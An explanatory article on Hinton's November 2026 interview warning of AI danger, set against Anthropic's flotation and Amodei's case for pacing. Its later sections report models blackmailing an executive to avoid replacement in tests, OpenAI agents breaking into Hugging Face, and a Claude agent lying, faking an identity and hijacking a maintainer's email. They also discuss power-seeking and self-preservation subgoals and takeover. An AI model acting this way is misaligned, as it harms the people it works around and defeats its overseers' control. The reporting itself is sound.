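# Geoffrey Hinton's November 2026 Channel 4 News interview on AI danger, Anthropic and the Hugging Face incident

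## What Hinton told Channel 4 News, and when

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the "Godfather of AI", told the British programme Channel 4 News that AI might exterminate humanity and that people are doing too little to prevent it. The journalist Siobhan Kennedy interviewed him the week Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public. Her article, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), came out on Friday 20 November in "InDepth", the programme's weekly long read. She says only that they spoke "earlier in the week", which means between Monday the 16th and Thursday the 19th, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hinton may well have spoken before anyone knew how the sale would go, and the article's remarks about investors are Kennedy's own.

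Little of what he told her was new. In the previous ten weeks, he had joined calls to slow AI down, addressed a briefing for US senators and given several long interviews, and some of his phrases come from those. The Channel 4 interview differs mainly in that it puts his warnings next to the case of a company that shares many of them but builds the technology anyway.

### Hinton and the technology

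Hinton has spent his career on neural networks, computer systems loosely based on the brain. Most of his field long thought the approach hopeless. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from December 2024, he compares its reception to that of continental drift, which geologists rejected for decades despite matching fossils and soils on separate continents. In 1986 he proposed a method for predicting the next word in a sequence, which CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes as the foundation of today's language models. He did much of his work at the University of Toronto, where he taught Ilya Sutskever, later a leading scientist at OpenAI, and he joined Google in 2013, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). He left Google in 2023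 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, Fortune reported. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. By then he had a regret about his career: "I wish I'd thought sooner about what was going to happen."

Programmers write the learning procedure for the systems Hinton warns about, and the network learns the rest from data. The network guesses the next word in a passage of text, and the procedure compares the guess with the real word and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, so that the next guess will be better. After a vast number of adjustments, the weights hold everything the system has learned, and no programmer chose them. Hinton told the Nobel interviewer that this is why people are wrong to call such systems computer programs.

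Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best known ones. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work on a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has built it yet. When Hinton talks about extermination, he is talking about superintelligence. The accident he discussed with Kennedy involved agents, which companies already use.

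### The flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The initial public offering (IPO) raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, and the shares opened at $111.50, according to Gibson's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026). No previous IPO had raised as much. SpaceX held the previous record, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic shares surge over 30% in world's biggest IPO* (2026).

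Reports of Anthropic's value differ because the share price moved. A Reuters story, which the forum user SeekAndFind (2026) reposted as *Anthropic hits $2 trillion market value in IPO debut; major indexes fall*, put the value at $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $2 trillion at the opening trade. By early afternoon the shares were at $100, which valued the company at about $1.8 trillion. *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (Bonifacic, 2026) therefore has a more cautious headline, and it describes the $2 trillion mark as a brief peak.

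But Kennedy also notes that Anthropic has yet to make a net profit and has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure. *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the company's filing for the flotation disclosed a loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. That is almost exactly what the share sale raised, although an accounting loss is not necessarily cash spent.

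Kennedy argues that the buyers had fair warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said publicly that criminals or terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, and that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. If the boom ends badly, she writes, the new shareholders "only have themselves to blame". She compares their mood to the "irrational exuberance" that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, saw in the stock market of the late 1990s.

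The investor Paul Kedrosky gave her a different explanation. He likened the flotation to the last flight out of Saigon before the city fell in 1975, a final chance to make money "before things get really bad". On his account, people buy the shares partly because they are nervous about AI. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI has a reason to own part of the company responsible. If Kedrosky is right, the high price is poor evidence that investors disbelieve Amodei. It would be poor evidence about extinction in any case, because a buyer who thinks only of returns has little reason to pay less over an outcome that leaves no one alive to collect them.

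### Anthropic and the race

Kennedy mostly paraphrases Hinton's view of Anthropic. She writes that he thinks it is good that the company is at least warning of the dangers and talking about safety. He is, in her words, "not convinced" by the argument that Anthropic should carry on in case China gets there first.

Kennedy quotes Hinton asking what you would do if one company worried more about safety than its competitors. Would you "go and work for them in the hope they get there first"? "Or would you just try and slow everything down anyway?" He doesn't answer in the quoted passage, but Kennedy places him in the "slow it down, fast" camp.

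The paraphrase is about a race with China, while the quotation is about a race with other AI companies, and most of Anthropic's closest competitors are American. This difference affects whether slowing down could work. The US government could pass a law that held back every American laboratory at once, so that none of them lost ground to the others. Holding back Chinese laboratories as well would take an agreement between states or some form of pressure. A person could therefore accept Hinton's reply to the argument about rival companies and still think the argument about China is a good one.

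He had been more sympathetic to Anthropic earlier in the year. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentator's essay on Substack, quotes him as saying that the company is "caught in a bind", because it must raise money to compete, which makes it very hard to keep to its original aim of developing AI in a way that is good for people. The flotation fits that description closely, because it brought Anthropic the money to stay at the frontier but also many new shareholders who expect a return.

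### A "significant chance"

Kennedy then asked whether the worst-case scenarios were exaggerated, and whether AI could really rise up and exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," Hinton said. He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it, but that far too little work was going into how they could "share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

He gave no number in this exchange, though in earlier interviews he had put the chance of AI taking control at 10 to 20%. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reported that in September he had called the risk of losing control of AI significant and said that experts were guessing at the odds. He told the Nobel interviewer in 2024 that it was crazy to say everything would be fine, and equally crazy to say that AI would inevitably take over. By "significant" he therefore means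 that the danger is too large to ignore, though he thinks people can only guess at its size.

Kennedy reports, again in paraphrase, that Hinton thinks the world is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, each better at the job than the last, with little or no human work. She calls this the Rubicon that he and others do not want to cross without sufficient regulation and safety systems, since superintelligence could follow quickly. She also writes of AI "replicating itself", which is a looser idea, because a system that copies itself produces more of the same rather than something more capable. In December 2024, Hinton gave a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within four to 19 years, or between about 2028 and 2043. "Close", in Kennedy's paraphrase, refers to the earlier stage of recursive self-improvement.

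His description of the danger is conditional. He told her that a superintelligent AI would have many ways to get rid of people "if it wanted to", and that the trouble would start "if it saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted". In that case, "It could easily get rid of us." In September, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) had reported his view that an AI may come to want this because it adopts intermediate aims, or subgoals, that give it a reason to remove people even though no one asked it to.

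According to the introduction to Kennedy's article, Hinton told her that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. The introduction puts the phrase in quotation marks. Hinton had already used it a month earlier. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reported on 16 October that he had told the Guardian, "We're creating alien beings."

### Accidents, viruses and nuclear weapons

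The other dangers Hinton raised with Channel 4 News do not depend on superintelligence. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hinton compared this intrusion with the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. OpenAI said afterwards that it was restricting its models' internet access and isolating its test environments more strictly, according to Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026).

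The headline of Kennedy's article names a different nuclear accident. Hinton compares something that has already happened to Three Mile Island. He compares a large AI-caused accident that he expects, such as a long power cut or a week without a working financial system, to Chernobyl, the far worse Soviet disaster of 1986. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：今明两年就有可能发生人工智能领域的切尔诺贝利事故* (2026) that he had told the Guardian an accident on this scale could come in 2026 or 2027, in an interview that also dealt with Hugging Face. Three days later, Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, summed up his view as a question of when such an accident will happen, not whether it will. The prediction is testable because it gives a date and a rough description of what would count.

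Hinton also warned of viruses designed with AI. He has given this warning for years, usually describing the danger as coming from people. He told Fortune that there is "a big distinction" between bad actors misusing AI and AI itself becoming a bad actor. Misuse, he said, is already happening and "may happen very soon with viruses". In the Nobel interview he said AI makes it easier to design "things like Covid", so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He thought the danger was greater when companies publish the weights of large models, because anyone can then download a model and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, for their own purposes, and the company cannot recall the copies. He and Amodei largely agree about this kind of misuse. Kennedy notes that Amodei had spoken of AI and biological weapons on the day of the flotation.

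His last warning was that AI might gain access to the control of nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect attacks, decide on the use of nuclear weapons and transmit the orders. The warning could cover systems ranging from software that helps officers interpret radar signals to one that can send a launch order, and the risks of these are very different.

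### Slow down, build it first, or worry less

Hinton himself thinks development should slow down, but he does not think it can stop. In October he told the programme *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that the benefits in science and medicine are too great and the commercial interests too strong, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wants something like the US approval process for new medicines, in which a company must show an independent regulator evidence that a drug is safe before selling it. Each frontier model's release would be delayed until the evidence had been gathered and judged. He thought governments might have only a year or two to set this up. The same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, Constantin reports.

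Anthropic holds that a company that takes the danger seriously should build the technology first, and carefully, because others will build it regardless. It agrees with Hinton that the danger is real but disagrees about what to do. That disagreement has narrowed. Kennedy's article links to a Channel 4 News report that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed a call from Amodei to slow AI down. The remaining dispute is over what a company should do while nobody else is slowing down.

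Others think the danger is overstated. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions in the autumn, and Hinton responded in his "alien beings" interview. More cynical critics question the motives behind such warnings. When Anthropic staff warned of human extinction in September, weeks before the company's flotation, many people took it for "fear marketing" or a public relations blunder, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The marketing explanation is somewhat plausible for a company with shares to sell, but much less so for Hinton, who gave up his job at Google so that he could give these warnings.

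## Why Hinton calls AI systems alien beings

Hinton compared AI to an alien arrival more than three years before his Channel 4 News interview. In May 2023, on the day the New York Times announced he was leaving Google, he said it was "like aliens have landed on our planet", according to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He added that people had not quite noticed "because they speak very good English".

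Hinton later went from comparing AI to aliens to calling it alien. Heren reports in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans* that he told the radio presenter Andrew Marr in early 2025 that AI was an "alien technology". Briefly's *The Alien Intelligence in Your Pocket* also quotes him telling Marr "we're now creating beings" and "They are alien intelligences." That July, the organisers of a United Nations AI summit in Geneva called his session "Are we creating alien beings?" He gave lectures titled "Living with Alien Beings" at Queen's University in Ontario, in January 2026, and at MIT. Constantin reports that in his Guardian interview, published on 13 October 2026, he said of alien beings that "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that".

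But Hinton also told the Big Technology podcast in June 2026 that things without biology could be "other beings like us", according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He thinks AI systems are alien in how they store knowledge and pass it on, but like people in that they understand what they read and have experiences. The danger comes from their having goals.

### Copies that learn together

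A digital computer stores a network's weights as exact numbers, so engineers can run the same network on thousands of machines at once. Each copy processes a different portion of the data and computes a gradient, a list showing how to change each weight to reduce the copy's errors. The machines average the gradients and every copy applies the average, so the copies remain identical and each learns from data that only one of them processed. In his lecture at Queen's, Hinton asked the audience to imagine a thousand students who each take one course and come out knowing the material from all thousand, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

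People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same cells and wiring. The strength of a connection in one brain means nothing in another. A person has to put knowledge into sentences, and the listener has to learn it over again. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a transcript of the Geneva session, has Hinton putting a sentence at about 100 bits and comparing that with a model of a trillion weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, a common format, one exchange between copies comes to

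10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits,

or as many bits as 160 billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 25,000 years to get through them.

But this greatly overstates how much knowledge is shared, because much of a gradient is redundant. Lin, Han and colleagues cut the data exchanged by a factor of 270 to 600 in the networks they tested, with no loss of accuracy (*Deep Gradient Compression*, 2018). Even a 600-fold cut would leave the equivalent of more than 250 million sentences.

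Because the copies start out identical, the only new information in a copy's gradient comes from the text it has just read, and the gradient can't hold more of it than the text did. At Hinton's estimate of about six bits per word, a copy that has read a million words has taken in about six million bits, or 60,000 sentences' worth, even if its gradient takes up trillions of bits. The copies could share the text instead, but sharing gradients means only one of them has to do the work of learning from it. Ten thousand copies that study for a day don't gain quite as much as one copy would from ten thousand days, since they learn some of the same things, but no group of people can do anything similar. Hinton's claim that digital systems share information "billions of times more efficiently" is right about how many bits the copies can exchange, but it overstates how much new information those bits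 contain.

The pooling also happens mainly during training. A company usually fixes a model's weights before releasing it, so a copy that learns something from one customer doesn't pass it on to the copies serving other customers.

Hinton came to this argument through work on the alternative, analog hardware, which computes with continuous voltages, roughly as the brain does. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he looked for a way to train networks on cheap hardware of this kind. The standard training method traces each error back through the network to the weights responsible, which requires an exact description of what the hardware computed. Hinton's method runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. This doesn't require an exact description of the hardware,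 so every chip could be slightly different.

Such hardware would save a lot of energy. An analog circuit can multiply in one step, because voltage times conductance gives a current, whereas a digital chip needs roughly 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers. But the weights suit only the chip that learned them, and they are useless when it fails. Hinton named this "mortal computation". In the paper he thought the tradeoff might be worthwhile, since it could let a network with a trillion weights run on a few watts. Within months he was more struck by what digital systems gain by using more energy. "Many churches claim they can do resurrection," he said at Queen's, "but we can actually do it." He meant that engineers can destroy all the hardware, rebuild it and load the weights again.

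He has also compared the number of connections in brains and chatbots. People have about 100 trillion neural connections and the biggest chatbots of 2023 had about 1 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more facts than anyone does (Hogg, 2023). Hinton infers that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. The comparison leaves out how much the chatbots read, which was more than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Brains still seem to be much better at learning a lot from a little, and the advantage of digital systems is how much experience they can pool.

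Hinton thinks a shortage of text might not hold the models back for long. At a company conference in New York in May 2026, he said that a model can reason from its beliefs to a new conclusion, notice that this contradicts something else it believes, and learn from the conflict without any new data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Mathematics is especially suited to this kind of learning because a system can make its own conjectures and check them. Hinton was delighted that an AI had solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that same morning, using methods from a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. This is evidence that models can go beyond their training text, at least where they can check the answer.

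### Understanding and experience

Hinton rejects the common objection that language models have no understanding to pool, only statistics about which words tend to follow which. In his account, a model turns each word into a long list of numbers that stand for features of its meaning, then adjusts each word's features to fit the words around it. He compares the words to Lego blocks that change shape until they lock together. The model builds sentences from these features as needed instead of retrieving stored ones. He thinks human memory works the same way, and that this is why both people and chatbots confidently make things up.

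Hinton has a favourite example against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that a language model could not tell "John is easy to please" from "John is eager to please". The sentences look alike, but in the first other people please John, and in the second John does the pleasing. Chatbots get this right, so they plainly have some understanding, if understanding means using the meaning of a sentence to answer questions about it.

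Subjective experience is much more disputed. Hinton asks people to imagine a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm, which points correctly to an object in front of it. Someone secretly puts a prism over the lens, and the chatbot points to the wrong place. When told about the prism, it replies that the object is really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it to one side. Hinton says the chatbot is then using the words "subjective experience" exactly as people do. He thinks that people who report an experience are describing what the world would have to be like for their senses to be accurate. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in rejecting the idea of an inner theatre that only its owner can watch.

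Most people feel sure he is wrong about this. In the abstract of his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton says they use the words well enough but have a mistaken theory of what the words mean, and he offers "horizontal" and "vertical" as a parallel. In lectures, he demonstrates this with rods thrown into the air and frozen there. About 115 rods are within one degree of horizontal for each one within one degree of vertical, because there is only one vertical line and a whole circle of horizontal ones (the ratio is sin 1° / (1 − cos 1°)). People tend to expect equal numbers, even though they have used both words all their lives.

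That shows that a confident intuition may be mistaken, but not that this one is. A model trained on many human accounts of optical illusions would produce the sentence about the prism whether or not it felt anything. According to Lichtenberg, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point after the New York talk, writing that researchers are building "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of actual beings, not the beings themselves. The writer Ted Chiang has compared belief in a conscious chatbot to taking a convincing deepfake for real footage.

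Hinton would reply that "whether or not it felt anything" reintroduces the inner theatre. But his own definition is very broad. A thermostat with a lit match beneath it is in a state that a hot room would normally cause, yet hardly anyone thinks it experiences a hot room. Hinton needs to say what the chatbot has that the thermostat lacks. The chatbot can talk about its state, but Marcus and Chiang don't accept that as evidence.

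Hinton's other argument is weaker. He told Big Technology that researchers describe chatbots as "aware" that someone is testing them, and that in ordinary speech "aware" means conscious. But researchers use the word when they observe a model mentioning the test or changing its behaviour.

Hinton's warning does not depend on whether AI systems really are beings, though Lichtenberg thinks it loses much of its urgency if they are not. A chess program defends its queen and removes whatever threatens it, and its opponent loses whether or not the program feels anything. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* places the danger in "the capability and the incentive", and both can be tested. Consciousness would matter a great deal to questions about what people owe these systems, such as whether it is wrong to delete one.

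### Why a system with goals might want control

An AI agent has to break a task into subgoals. Hinton's example in Geneva was a trip from Switzerland to North America, which requires getting to an airport. Some subgoals, such as gaining power and staying switched on, help with almost any task, because an agent can do more of what it set out to do if it has more power and can do nothing if someone switches it off. Hinton expects capable agents to work this out themselves. "It's not an instinct," he said of self-preservation. "It would be figured out by them."

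The idea is older than language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal from being changed, unless its designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost any aim. Hinton gave his own version in Toronto in November 2026, when he said the "central difficulty" is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

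Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues formalised part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If rewards are assigned to the four outcomes at random, shutdown has the highest reward in only one case out of four, so an agent that maximises its final reward stays on in the other three. With n outcomes open to an agent that stays on, the share is n/(n + 1). The theorem extends this to any environment with a certain kind of symmetry, where the outcomes an agent can reach by keeping its options open include a match for each outcome it could reach otherwise, plus others. In these environments, the best policy keeps options open for most ways of distributing rewards among the outcomes.

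The theorem has two large limits. It concerns perfectly optimal policies, which trained networks rarely have, and its result is a count over all possible rewards, whereas developers choose theirs with some care. Turner and his colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. They did prove that the incentive to seek power is common to goals in general, so a designer can't avoid it merely by leaving out malice. Whether a particular trained model acts on that incentive has to be tested by experiment.

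Hinton thinks greater intelligence can make AI safer in some respects. In September 2026, according to Ma, he described an AI tasked with reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. This resolves the old worry about a machine that follows instructions too literally, but a system can know what people meant and still not care. Hinton added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

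Hinton also makes a separate argument about competition. He told Marr that if one system has even a slight desire for more copies of itself, such systems will multiply and compete for computing power. Evolution made people fiercely loyal to their own group and hostile to outsiders in much the same way. He told the New York audience that the race between companies could also lead to beings "that aren't nice". This argument depends on systems reproducing and varying with little human control, which the subgoal argument does not require.

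Hinton expects a dangerous AI system to talk people out of switching it off, even while they still can. He told Marr that an adult could get a group of three-year-olds to hand over power by promising them free candy for a week. At Queen's, he pointed out that a person can cause an invasion of the US Capitol by talking, without going there.

### What models have done in tests

As evidence, Hinton usually cites a model that has already tried blackmail. "It wasn't trained to do that," he said in Geneva. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues working with Anthropic, describes the fullest version of the experiment, which tested 16 models from several developers.

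The researchers gave each model control of the email account at an invented company and, in the main version, the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then read messages indicating that the company was changing direction and that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody asked the models to use the affair, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway. Explicit instructions against such behavior made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

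These numbers do not show how often models blackmail people in practice, because the researchers had closed off most of the harmless options and made the compromising secret hard to miss. They acknowledged both points and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This may suggest that the model was not simply playing along with an obvious story, but a model's statements about its own beliefs are weak evidence either way.

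*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on AI scheming more broadly. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into what they saw. Hinton's remark that nobody trained the model to blackmail raises a related problem. The model's training text included many examples of people blackmailing each other and of fictional computers resisting being turned off. The model may have worked out a subgoal, or it may have continued a familiar plot. The harm to the victim would be much the same, but only the first explanation would support Hinton's account of where the danger comes from.

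Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. A year later, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real public software project during a test at that institute, while working as an agent on a cybersecurity challenge. It lied to the project's maintainer and used a false identity to vouch for the code, and by Field's account it also broke into the maintainer's email. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, described the case at the Toronto event and said the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle".

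The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says no harm resulted. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that an attack would be harmful. This is close to what Hinton means when he says that a system can know what people want without wanting it. The test was still unusual because the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, but nobody had scripted the maintainer as a victim.

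The case supports only part of the subgoal argument. The maintainer was blocking the agent's task but did not threaten the agent itself, so the episode is evidence that a model will get around people who are in its way, but little evidence about self-preservation. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may behave better or just be better at recognising a test, and these experiments can't fully separate the two.

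### The briefing for senators

Hinton argued his case at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a private briefing for both parties on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the other announced speakers, including the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Hinton told journalists afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.

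Hinton later said the senators most liked his comparison with the approval of new medicines. He described regulation as a steering wheel for AI, while critics tend to see it as a brake. In October, a podcast host asked him whether the meeting had given him more faith in the political system. According to 虎嗅网, he said it had, slightly, but that the senators who chose to come were already the most concerned about AI and could not represent Congress as a whole.

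The subgoal argument helps explain why Hinton asks for proof of safety before release. If a capable system has reasons to resist correction, a regulator that waits for evidence of harm may get it too late to act. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian. Most products don't resist correction, so it is often reasonable to release them first and fix faults later.

### AI as a mother

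Since August 2025, Hinton has proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He assumes that people will not stay in charge. He says technology executives imagine a superintelligent assistant that carries out their orders, like the crew in *Star Trek*. The only case he knows of in nature where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, because evolution made it very hard for her to ignore the baby's crying. He wants developers to build AI that cares about people more than about itself, and he expects such AI to restrain any hostile systems that people can no longer control. In October 2026 he said humanity was "toast" unless AI learned to care about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

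The argument about subgoals also supports the proposal. Omohundro expected a system to protect its goals from change, which is dangerous if the goals are bad. But a system that really cared about people would have the same reason to protect that concern. Hinton says most mothers would refuse the chance to stop minding when their baby cries. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right once, before the system is capable enough to defend them.

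Nobody knows how to do that. Training on people's ratings rewards answers that people like, which Hinton says is "not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". He suggests choosing training text more carefully, since no one would teach a child to read from "the diaries of serial killers", and trying many different approaches to building better beings. According to Stellar Moments, he admits that the proposal "is not very good".

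Hinton thinks rival countries could cooperate on making AI benevolent. He expects little agreement on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, because governments use them against each other. But neither the Chinese Communist Party nor Donald Trump wants AI to take over, because each wants to stay in charge. He therefore thinks a country that found a way to make AI benevolent would tell the others at once, and could do so without revealing how to build its best models. This is plausible for research on AI's motives, as long as the same methods don't also make a country's AI more useful.

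Other researchers dislike Hinton's comparison of people to babies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, told CNN in August 2025 that it was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, replied that developers should build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy. LeCun thinks people can keep control by design, but Hinton doubts this would work for anything much smarter than they are. Li objects to giving up control at all. The analogy doesn't adequately answer her objection, because a baby decides very little even though it has its mother's attention, and the people in Hinton's scheme would never grow out of that position.

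### The estimates

Hinton's estimates of the risk vary more than the frequent "10 to 20%" suggests, partly because they refer to different events. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years; his earlier figure was 10%. In Geneva the following July he agreed to a figure of about 20% within 20 years and confirmed that he meant the chance that AI "devours all of us". In other interviews he has used 10 to 20% for the chance that AI takes control, which people might survive.

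If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's Geneva figure of 20% in 20 years would mean about 1.1% a year, roughly one and a half to three times the 0.4 to 0.7% a year implied by 10 to 20% in 30 years. Hinton would not claim that much precision, since he said in the same conversation that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". In 2024 he explained that he personally put the risk above 50% and gave the lower range to allow for colleagues who were less worried, so 10 to 20% is a compromise between his view and theirs.

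The range has hardly moved since, although Hinton said in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Christiano, on the same stage, spoke of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. When Jensen Huang complained that Hinton's figure had no scientific basis, Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk and wasn't predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works only if the 10% is roughly right, and his support for that figure consists of the arguments about goals and control, a few experiments, and his own judgement.

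## Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

In Hinton's comparison with a bus, passengers can only accept or refuse the chance of a crash. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the month of the flotation, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This gives anyone who agrees with him a reason to develop AI themselves.

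### A careful company at the front

Amodei's case starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the present trend would probably produce it. If he is right, a company that stays out for safety's sake leaves the work to people who worry less about safety, and the technology still gets built.

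Amodei calls Anthropic's alternative the "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and it tries to make responsible behaviour an advantage in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

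Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this drawback is too great. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better standards, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can set an example too, though less powerfully. This is a real weakness in Amodei's case, which is much stronger for keeping a careful company near the front than for putting it in the lead.

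### Warnings to investors

Anthropic repeated some of its warnings in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It said future Claude models might develop self-preserving or manipulative behaviour, and listed existential risks from advanced AI alongside legal and commercial risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (2026). In an amended filing on 10 November, it added that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

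The filing is weak evidence of how likely these dangers are. Companies list almost anything that might hurt investors, because shareholders can sue them for omitting a serious risk. But a securities filing is also an odd place for advertising, which is what many critics consider Anthropic's warnings to be. If one of these dangers occurs, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

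### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its own successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

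Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. (Slowing down in 2023 might still have given governments more time to prepare, which he doesn't consider in that passage.)

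His plan has three steps, each with different conditions.

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
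2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

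Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving the evaluators access. He presented the slowdown itself as a coordinated effort that would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead.

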